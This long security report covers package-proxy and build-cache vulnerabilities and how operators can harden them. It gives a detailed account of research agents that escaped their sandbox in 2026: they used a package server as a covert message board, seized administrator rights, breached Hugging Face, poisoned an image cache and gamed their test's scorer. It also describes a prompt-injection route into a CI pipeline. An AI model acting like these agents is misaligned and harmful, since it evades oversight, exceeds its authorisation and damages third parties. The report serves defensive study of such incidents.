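The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-82329, followed on August 28. Under the default configuration, an attacker who can reach the server over the network may bypass authentication and gain administrator rights without an account. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329*, the official record, gives the flaw a score of 9.8. JFrog fixed it in version 7.161.20 and in five older release lines, and offered a configuration change for operators who could not upgrade quickly.

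Attackers began exploiting the Artifactory flaw within days, according to Kovacs's *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (2026). CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2. On September 11 it added two more Artifactory flaws, one of them from the July 27 set, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

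Many operators were slow to upgrade. Wiz found that 49% of the Artifactory servers it scanned were still vulnerable to the authentication bypass two weeks after the fix, and 59% were still vulnerable to the exploited flaw from July after six weeks (Smith, 2026, *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*). Wiz also found that attackers had installed back doors on compromised servers.

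The authentication bypass can be worse for a sandbox than request forgery. An agent that becomes administrator of the proxy can change the upstream addresses the proxy fetches packages from, so restrictions in the proxy's own settings no longer hold. To attempt this, the agent needs only the network connection that the operator deliberately left open.

A compromised package server also endangers everyone who installs from it. In September 2026, attackers compromised the Artifactory server of OpenInfra Europe, an organization that supports open-source infrastructure software, and may have tampered with its packages (Zorz, 2026, *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*).

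JFrog's advisory list gained 43 entries between July 27 and August 28, compared with 20 in the preceding four and a half years. A more thorough search probably explains much of the increase, but the numbers are still a reason to expect more flaws in a product of this size. JFrog has continued to release updates, and its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists version 7.173.18 from November 3, 2026.

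### A similar flaw in Nexus Repository

Sonatype's Nexus Repository, a competing package server, has had the same kind of flaw. Sonatype (2026) disclosed in January that an administrator could give a proxy repository an address that made the server connect to internal systems or to a cloud metadata service. These services give cloud machines information about themselves, which can include temporary credentials.

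The flaw is harder to exploit than those in Artifactory because the attacker needs administrator rights and a user must then request a package through the repository. An agent with an ordinary login would first have to gain higher privileges. Sonatype knew of no attacks when it published the advisory.

Version 3.88.0 introduced a check that can block requests to private networks, but operators have to switch it on, so upgrading alone does not fully fix the problem. Sonatype planned to enable the check by default in version 3.90.0 but dropped that plan in February 2026. The check can interrupt legitimate connections to internal package servers, so operators may need to list those servers as exceptions.

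When enabled, the check protects internal systems from requests sent through the proxy. An agent sandbox also needs limits on the proxy's access to public websites, which the check does not provide.

Nexus's score uses CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the vulnerable product separately from harm to other systems. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0600* (2026) lists no harm to Nexus and a high risk to the confidentiality of other systems. This breakdown describes a confused deputy more accurately than the scores for the Artifactory flaws do. The overall score is still only 6.2, partly because the attacker must be an administrator.

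### Hardening a registry proxy

Operators should install security updates for a registry proxy as quickly as they would for a server on the public internet. But updating the proxy and blocking vulnerable paths protect only against known flaws. In early July, OpenAI blocked the Artifactory paths it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Within days, agents got out through a different vulnerability.

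**Egress rules on the proxy.** The most useful protection is a firewall that lets the proxy contact only the registries it needs. This limits the damage from undiscovered request-forgery flaws. The firewall has to be outside the proxy so an agent that takes over the proxy cannot change the rules. OpenAI now uses network gateways and independent firewalls, with further controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. The rules should also restrict access to internal addresses. Sonatype recommends blocking its server's access to cloud metadata services and sensitive internal networks.

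These rules do not stop an agent from sending data to a permitted registry that accepts uploads.

**Fixed upstream addresses.** The proxy's own settings should list every host it may fetch from, including separate download hosts, and the proxy should check the destination again after each redirect. Operators should review existing entries for addresses they do not recognize or no longer need. If a host serves many unrelated projects, restricting the host may not be enough, and operators may want to restrict the path as well. Path restrictions can also fail, as when one of the August 12 flaws let some users obtain content outside the configured path.

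**Separate credentials.** Each workload should have its own short-lived credential that can only read the repositories it needs. In the *Arctic-SWE* setup, the package proxy requires authentication and allows access only from the sandbox workload. OpenAI removed its shared credential from new workloads in early July. Separate credentials limit which repositories an agent can use and make its requests easier to trace, but they do not stop it from exploiting a flaw that requires only read access.

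Credentials for fetching packages should not permit uploads, since agents can use upload access to exchange files, as they did at OpenAI. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) advises operators to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach.

Operators should also turn off anonymous access, which JFrog suggested as a workaround for a critical flaw in 2024. This is no guarantee either, because one of the flaws CISA listed in September could give an unauthenticated caller an internal anonymous-user token even with anonymous access disabled.

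If agents need only Python packages, the operator can avoid some flaws by removing the proxy's repositories for other formats. Exploiting the Cargo flaw, for example, required read access to a Cargo remote repository. Sonatype states that the flaw in its software does not affect installations without proxy repositories. Removing formats does not help against flaws in shared parts of the software, such as the login system.

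An operator can also give sandboxes their own proxy, separate from the one that developers and production builds use. An agent that takes over the sandbox proxy then cannot use it to alter the packages that the rest of the company installs.

OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research containers. High-risk workloads can now use only a cached internet service, and other research workloads need case-by-case approval to fetch live content.

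## How OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package proxy in 2026

OpenAI cut its research containers off from the package server Artifactory on July 20, 2026, eight weeks after agents first used it to reach the internet. In those weeks, agents took over the server and OpenAI rebuilt it. Agents then got out again through a new flaw and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on August 26, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared. METR is an independent organization that tests AI models. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, so the account of earlier events comes almost entirely from OpenAI. They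 left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that it probably made errors they did not catch.

### Notes left on the package server

The first file that agents are known to have written to Artifactory dates from April 20. OpenAI's more detailed account begins on May 8, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to use server-side request forgery to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file on the server.

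Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in another container might have a copy, so it left a note on Artifactory, the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, other agents exploring Artifactory found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

The Artifactory credential that many workloads shared made this easy, because it let agents write files as well as install packages. OpenAI had put each agent in a separate container, but the containers could all reach the same writable store.

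### Internet access in May, administrator rights in June

On May 26, agents used request forgery, partly with information from the board, to make Artifactory fetch outside content for them. The same day, other agents went through WebCache, OpenAI's internal web service. They set up a small relay on Hugging Face's site using logins that people had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that this relay played a part in the July attack.

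OpenAI says its agents sent their first forged request to an arbitrary destination on June 4, and their first to an internal service on June 12. On June 11, OpenAI began training a new experimental model, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI designed this model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. It had access to Artifactory and could read what earlier agents had left there.

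The takeover came on June 26, during a run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must build a working attack from a known vulnerability in real software. Agents used the shared credential and a flaw in Artifactory's token renewal to become administrators. They created their own administrator accounts, and by June 29 they were running commands on the server.

### The rebuild of July 6 and the second message board

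Agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it became unavailable late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, OpenAI's staff found signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and the new server blocked the vulnerable paths OpenAI knew about. According to METR, OpenAI said that switching servers also erased the old messages.

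At 12:56 UTC on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. They had found another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

Later that day, agents also made a new message board by creating folders in one of Artifactory's package caches and writing messages in the folder names. Other agents could read the messages by listing the cache. According to METR, this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Removing the shared credential had therefore closed only one way of leaving messages. Artifactory also did not hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see what others were installing even before anyone posted a message.

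METR traces the main board to an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

As the board grew, the agents began to assign jobs to one another, ask others to hold off before risky changes, and share large files by splitting them across many entries. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13.

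### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% of them quickly joined it. About 95% of the agents involved ran the experimental model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares do not show which model's agents were more likely to join, because they also depend on how many agents ran each model.

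Agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material about their tests. On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through Artifactory instead. The same day, agents took over an exposed application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. From there, they could use the internet more freely than through a package server.

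On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files, including production credentials. That afternoon another agent ran commands on one of those servers. From that server process, the agents gained administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

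In total, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents were still using Artifactory on July 12, when one of them used it to bring a private 731 MB file into OpenAI's own environment.

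The attack ended partly by chance. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators METR identified. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but does not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

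Agents had meanwhile kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. They regained administrator rights on Artifactory on July 13, and they also planted a false image in its cache. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material left over in the cache and used it to become administrators again. They then took control of the group of machines that ran Artifactory. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access.

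OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests that evening. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. That is how the companies learned they were working on the same incident.

### Unsolved tasks, long runs and training rewards

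ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task may still be solvable, but METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the vulnerability provided.

The tests also steered agents toward the package server, Artifactory, because the task was to exploit software. When an agent could not exploit a piece of software, it often considered downloading a different version or looking for instructions online, and Artifactory was the tool it had for both.

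To prove that an attack had succeeded, agents had to submit a "flag", a secret piece of text. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task, calculating the flag without attacking anything. They kept working because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for the intended method. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the calculated flags would have been enough, but much of the agents' later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around it.

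METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI gave some of them far larger reasoning allowances than its customers get, and many ran for several days. They rarely gave up on a task, and OpenAI found that over time they often turned to methods the rules didn't allow.

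Training had also rewarded this kind of behavior, and rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to copy the original and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no permitted way to set it. It gained full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward.

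OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the experimental model and found that agents tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents learned that cooperation helped them when they trained with an official collaboration tool, and so looked for other channels when the tool was missing.

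These findings are consistent with each other, but they do not show how much each cause contributed, because the unsolved tasks, the long runs and the earlier rewards all affected the same agents at the same time.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem several times before July 19.

| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
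| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for reachable network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found an unauthorized administrator-level takeover of Artifactory | Rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7 |

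The June 27 alert was the best opportunity to stop the run. It came a day after agents had become administrators and a week before the outage, and the responders correctly identified the message board and the route through Artifactory. Stopping the run then would have given them time to examine the server while the agents were inactive.

OpenAI states that when it rebuilt the server, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. It accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI may also have received more general warnings. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had heard, after earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident of this kind.

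In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz most strongly criticizes OpenAI's decision to continue training after the rebuild. OpenAI had fixed the server but kept models that had spent weeks training with access to the board, where agents shared ways to cheat and hack. OpenAI's own account partly supports the criticism, because the agents that built the new board on July 8 had trained while the old board and the internet access existed.

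### What OpenAI disclosed in July and in August

OpenAI (2026) published a brief first account of the incident on July 21, the day after it learned of its own role, and called its findings preliminary. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a meeting with journalists two days later and said that OpenAI was still investigating. OpenAI added details on July 28, gave its Black Hat talk on August 5 and published the full report three weeks later.

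| Subject | Disclosure of July 21 | Report of August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the behavior | During a cybersecurity test | Files in April, then messages and internet access during training in May |
| Route to the internet | A zero-day in the package proxy, then movement through the network to a machine with internet access | Artifactory itself relayed the agents' requests and was the main way out |
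| Contact between agents | No mention | A message board on the package server |
| Earlier alerts and takeovers | No mention | Alert of June 27, takeover found on July 5 |
| Experimental model | "Pre-release model" | Internal research model, not intended for release |

OpenAI had already corrected the description of the model on July 28. The most important omission was the earlier takeover. On July 21, OpenAI may not have known about the events of May, but its staff had rebuilt a compromised Artifactory server 15 days earlier. Readers of the first disclosure would have thought the breakout was a single event in an otherwise sound environment.

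The two August accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find or steal solutions, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their work.

### A badly built sandbox or misaligned models

Some critics see the incident mainly as a failure of ordinary security. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that some experts think OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that giving the agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said the agents relied on request forgery and exposed credentials, which human attackers exploit every day. He found the agents' speed and coordination new, according to SC Media UK's *1,200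 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026).

OpenAI's setup was not unusual. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) points out that ExploitGym also let agents install packages from a short list of permitted sources. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the difference was the models' capability. If Saxe is right, other companies with similar sandboxes have the same problem.

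Mowshowitz argues that the incident was fundamentally an alignment failure, meaning that the models pursued goals their developer did not want. The best evidence is the agents' behavior in May, when they were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file and nobody had asked them to hack anything. Agents in July also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents hesitated and at least one refused to take part, but METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what agents did.

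OpenAI calls the behavior misaligned but describes the circumstances as rare and unexpected. It points out that these agents ran without the safeguards in its products. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and supporting software of its commercial products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Even a much lower rate may still produce some attempts when a company launches tens of thousands of agents.

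The agents got out through a flaw in the sandbox, but so many of them tried because of their training. On July 9 the firewall blocked a direct connection from an agent that controlled its whole virtual machine, but the same agent got through using the package server. A package source without its own internet connection would have closed that route whatever the agents wanted. But fixing individual flaws did not stop agents that kept searching, and they got out again two days after the rebuild. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

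### Whether faster repair would have helped

JFrog instead calls the speed of repair "the leading security factor" and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog doesn't specify which event it means. The claim is correct if counted from the July 4 outage, but agents had become administrators more than nine days before the rebuild and had first reached the internet through Artifactory almost six weeks before it.

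Once OpenAI's staff understood that they had a security problem, they opened an incident, at 19:50 UTC on July 5, and had a rebuilt server online less than five and a half hours later. Few operators could respond much faster, but agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the server coming online. That figure overstates how well the repair held, because the cybersecurity tests did not resume until July 7. METR's earliest transcripts from those tests begin around 21:00 UTC that day, about three hours before the new breakout.

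Faster patching would have given the agents less time to use the old flaw, but they got out through a new one that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, so no patch existed. A separate firewall limiting Artifactory to the registries it needed would have worked against both flaws.

Quick patching matters more for JFrog's other customers, because outside attackers began to exploit some of these flaws after JFrog published them. In its post, JFrog also recommends extra layers of defense around agents, so it does not present quick patching as sufficient.

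### What OpenAI shut down

OpenAI at first responded much more drastically to the July 19 alert than it had in early July. Within hours it began stopping all ExploitGym runs, and by July 20 nobody at the company could start a new one. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They also began fully rebuilding the compromised machines and the storage behind them.

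OpenAI then tightened the restrictions on its research containers. It initially denied them all outbound network access and required every workload to run in a small virtual machine, which isolates code from the host more strictly than a container does. It also greatly reduced the connections to WebCache, blocked the containers' access to Artifactory, and then removed the package server from the environment.

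OpenAI dealt with the models last. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the experimental model's family and locked away the models' weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the experimental model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version that was still running.

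## Build caches that several users can write to

OpenAI's agents could exchange files and messages through Artifactory because many workloads shared it. A build cache is similarly shared by design, and jobs run the files they fetch from it, so one job can pass malicious code to another.

### How a cache decides that it can reuse a result

A cache entry consists of a key and stored content. *Is Your Build Cache Giving Every Developer Production Access?* (Savkin, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the build system hashes the input files and looks for an entry with that hash as its key. If it finds one, it downloads the stored result; otherwise, it builds the program and uploads the result for later jobs. In Savkin's example, caching cuts a 10-minute process to seconds.

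Reusing a cache entry works only if the same inputs always produce the same output. A job that reuses an entry skips the build, so it doesn't check that they do. Even an honest mistake can make this untrue. The company behind the build tool Nx found a task in its own code that read files missing from the task's list of inputs. The company explains that a change to those files would not have changed the cache key, so the cache could have returned an outdated result.

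Caches and package stores use several kinds of key, and a match means something different for each.

| Key | Example | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen name | The tag of a container image, such as "latest" | Someone stored content under this name |
| A hash of the declared inputs | Bazel's action cache | Someone stored this as the result for these inputs |
| A hash of the content itself | Bazel's store of output files | The content is exactly what the client asked for |

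GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running a project's automated jobs, lets each project choose its cache keys. Projects often combine the operating system and a hash of the lockfile into a key, and store their folder of installed packages under it. The hash doesn't cover the folder, so a job can store altered packages under a correct key.

A store indexed by content hashes is much harder to poison, because altered content has a different hash. This protection only works if the client gets the expected hash from a source it can trust.

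### From a low-privilege job to a high-privilege one

Cache poisoning means making a cache store false content under a trusted name. It is most useful to an attacker when the job that reads the entry has more access than the job that wrote it.

Suppose a project tests pull requests, which are code changes that outsiders propose. The test job runs strangers' code, so the maintainers give it no credentials. A separate release job runs only reviewed code and holds the credentials for publishing new versions. If the two jobs share a cache, a stranger's code can store an altered package during the test. The release job may later load and run that package, giving it access to the credentials that the maintainers withheld from the test job.

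In a proposal for better cache isolation, GitHub explains that it automatically gave every job a cache credential, whatever permissions the maintainers had set. A job with read-only access to the code could therefore still write to the cache, which maintainers could easily overlook.

A coding agent often belongs on the low-privilege side of this boundary. It reads text from strangers and installs unreviewed packages, so an operator should not assume that its build results are safe for other jobs.

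### Ultralytics, December 2024

On December 4, 2024, an attacker published a malicious version of Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads. The malicious version fetched a cryptocurrency miner. The attacker had exploited a known type of flaw in the project's GitHub jobs, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attack on Ultralytics targeted the project's build cache. The first malicious version stayed online for about 12 hours and the second for one hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). On December 7 the attacker bypassed the project's build jobs and published two more versions directly, using an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked.

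Provenance records helped investigators tell the two rounds apart. The first two versions had valid records because the project's real release job had published them, which pointed investigators to the source code or the build. The later versions had none. The records did not stop anyone from installing any of the four versions.

PyPI removed all four versions. It advises projects not to use shared caches when building and publishing releases, and to revoke every long-lived credential after a compromise, since the attacker has probably copied it.

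### The Nx remote-cache flaw, CVE-2025-36852

The Nx flaw became public on June 10, 2025, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-36852* (2025). It affects add-ons that let Nx and other build tools keep a shared cache in ordinary cloud storage. The flaw is separate from the August 2025 attack on Nx packages.

These caches keep the first result they receive for each key. If a pull request contains the same source files as the main version of the code, both builds have the same key. But whoever opens the pull request can change how its build runs, and so produce a malicious result from the same files. If that build finishes first, the main version's build reuses the malicious result and may send it to production.

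Hashing the inputs does not prevent this, because the inputs are the same. Checksums and encryption don't help either. As Savkin explains in *CVE-2025-36852*, the result is already malicious when the system computes its checksum, so every later check succeeds. Savkin illustrates the danger with an invented employee passed over for promotion, and does not report a real attack that used the flaw.

Nx recommends a cache with two levels. Builds of protected branches, such as the main branch, write to a shared cache, and every other branch writes only to its own. Nx sells a service that works this way, so it has a commercial interest in describing self-hosted caches as dangerous. Its technical argument is still sound, and operators can get much of the protection without buying anything. CIRCL lists a user's note describing a cloud access rule that lets pull requests read the cache but lets only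 the main branch write to it.

### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with over five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a job in which Anthropic's model Claude read and sorted new bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could open a report, and Claude could run commands. This made the job vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads.

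The sorting job could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly test versions. Willison (2026) explains that both jobs used the same key for their folder of installed packages. GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes old entries when a project exceeds its storage limit, and another job can then reuse the key. An outsider could therefore have planted code for the nightly job to run.

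The nightly job's publishing credentials also worked for Cline's regular releases. The regular release job did not use the cache, but an attacker could still steal the credentials from the nightly job and publish a regular version with them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. He disclosed it publicly on February 9 in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. The company also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

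On February 17 someone used that token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It remained the current version for about eight hours. The only change was an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program. According to Cline, this did not affect the editor extensions that most people use.

The token probably leaked through the cache, but the published evidence is circumstantial. Khan found failures in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3 that matched the traces left by his own public tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. He considers the bug-report job the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

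Besides removing that job, Cline stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also began publishing to npm with a login through GitHub Actions instead of a stored token, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

### TanStack and GitHub's changes of 2026

Removing stored tokens does not protect a release job that loads a poisoned cache. On May 11, 2026, an outsider's pull request to TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, stored malicious code in the project's shared cache. The release job later loaded and ran the code, according to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*.

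Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in under six minutes, and that an outside researcher noticed within 20 minutes. No one had stolen an npm token. The malicious code took a temporary credential from the running release job, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of the maintainers' account.

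GitHub made two relevant changes the following month. In one, on June 18, it set its standard tool for fetching a project's code to reject outsiders' code in the most common dangerous setup (GitHub, 2026). A job can still fetch that code in other ways.

The second change, on June 26, was the rule that gives some untrusted runs read-only access to the cache. It applies when someone who is not a collaborator on the project can trigger the job and the job would otherwise write to the main branch's cache. Cline's bug-report job and TanStack's pull-request job meet both conditions, so the rule would probably have blocked both routes. Ordinary pull-request jobs can still write, but only to a separate cache.

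GitHub explains that jobs keep full access if they run on a schedule, after a code change or at a collaborator's command. So the rule does not cover a coding agent that a team runs every night. If the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or installs a malicious package, it can still write to the cache that the release job reads.

Project maintainers can close this gap themselves, because GitHub now lets them limit each job's access to the cache. GitHub's proposal described three levels (write, read and none) and recommended "none" for jobs that run AI agents. GitHub planned to keep "write" as the default, so projects that don't change the setting would get no protection from it. One commenter on the proposal warned that a nightly build with write access could still poison a release job.

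### Malicious versions that stay in a mirror

A cache can also serve malicious content for years even when everything in it is stored under the right name. Google runs a public mirror for packages in the Go programming language, which are called modules. Most Go developers use this mirror by default, and it works like a registry proxy.

In November 2021, Go's module mirror stored a malicious module whose name resembled that of BoltDB, a database that 8,367 other packages depend on. The module contained a back door that let its author run commands on users' machines. The author then pointed the same version number on GitHub to harmless code, so anyone who checked the source there found nothing wrong, but Go's tools kept downloading the malicious copy from the mirror. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, reports that this continued for more than three years before the security company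 Socket discovered it. The mirror no longer has the module, according to Fast Feed's *Go Module Mirror served backdoor to devs for 3+ years*.

Google designed the mirror to keep serving open-source modules after their developers delete them, so that other people's programs do not break (*Supply chain security for Go, Part 2*, 2023). Fixed copies also stop an attacker who takes over a project from changing versions that people already use. Boychenko considers this a net benefit for security despite the BoltDB case. However, someone has to remove malicious versions from the mirror itself, and reviewers have to read the mirror's copy instead of the source on GitHub. Mirrors of npm and PyPI have the same problem, and researchers have found deleted malicious packages on them.

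### The false image in OpenAI's Artifactory cache

On July 9, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents began trying to poison Artifactory's cache of container images, the packages of files and settings from which a system starts containers. The agent exploited a zero-day that made Artifactory fetch an image from an outside account and store it under the name of a trusted one. This was the Docker cache flaw that JFrog disclosed on August 12.

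The agent was trying to complete its test. ExploitGym gave each agent a target container to break into, and the trusted image was one that these targets used. If OpenAI's system had created or restarted the target from the false image, the target would have run the agent's code, and the agent would have controlled it without exploiting the intended vulnerability.

OpenAI confirmed that agents had published the false image in the outside account and that Artifactory had stored it under the trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image, so the attack apparently did not reach its target. OpenAI also says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

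Even without a victim, the case shows that read access to a cache can be enough to poison it if the server has a flaw. An earlier cache-poisoning vulnerability in Artifactory, from 2024, scored 9.3 and required no account, according to AVID's *JFrog Artifactory Cache Poisoning (CVE-2024-6915)* (2026).

### Remedies and their cost in speed

The best general remedy is to give each trust level its own cache. Trusted jobs fill a main cache that everyone can read, while each agent or pull request writes only to a private one. An agent then reuses the trusted results and its own earlier work, and rebuilds only what is in neither cache. However, if a thousand agents need the same new package, each may have to build it separately. The cache also has to identify jobs reliably, because an agent that can pose as a trusted job can write to the main cache. The cloud service Depot separates projects in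 a similar way. Since September 2025, one project can no longer read another's entries, according to Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025).

Read-only access is simpler, since agents use the main cache but save nothing to it. A job can still reuse results that the main branch has stored, but each run has to rebuild whatever has changed, even if an earlier run already did. Savkin's warning that every pull request then has to be rebuilt from scratch therefore seems exaggerated. GitHub suggests that a trusted job save the results that restricted jobs will need.

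Read-only access is a weaker protection for a registry proxy, because requesting a missing package makes the proxy store it. OpenAI's agents used this kind of access to leave messages for one another. Agents can also read any secrets that other jobs have left in a cache, so operators should keep credentials out of it.

Checking content hashes slows a system very little, since checking a file normally takes far less time than downloading or building it. Hashes work well for packages and container images. If OpenAI's evaluation system had requested the trusted image by its hash instead of its name, a false image would have failed the check. Build results are harder to protect this way, because nobody knows the correct hash until someone trustworthy has done the build. An operator can rebuild a result independently and compare the two, but this takes as long as working without a cache and works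 only if the build gives identical output each time.

Signed entries show who produced a result. The JavaScript package manager pnpm offers a shared cache in which users list the keys they trust, according to pnpm's *Shared side-effects cache*. Checking a signature is fast, but a job has to redo any work that has no trusted entry. A signature also doesn't show that the build was free of tampering. If every build, including an agent's, has the signing key, signing does not stop the Nx attack. Operators therefore have to give the key only to trusted jobs, which limits reuse about as much as read-only access does.

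Discarding the cache after each run adds the most work, because every run has to download and build everything again. But it removes whatever an earlier run left behind, such as the key material that OpenAI's agents used to regain administrator rights on July 19. Emptying a registry proxy's cache also removes old copies of malicious packages that the public registry has since deleted, but it would not have helped with the Go module, which the public mirror still served.

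An operator can limit the extra build time by discarding only what agents write and keeping a main cache that trusted jobs fill. Both PyPI and Khan recommend that release jobs use no shared cache. Khan estimates that this adds a few minutes of build time, and it affects only releases.

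## How data leaves through approved destinations

Separate caches limit what agents inside a company can pass to one another, but not what an agent sends to outside services the operator has approved. An agent can exfiltrate data, meaning move it out of an environment without permission, without breaking any network rule if an approved service delivers the data to a stranger.

### One host name, many customers

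Code hosts, package registries, storage services and model providers each serve many customers under one host name. An allowlist that filters only by host name therefore allows uploads to a stranger's account as well as to the company's own account on the same host. The two uploads differ only in the credential or path in the request, which the filter doesn't check.

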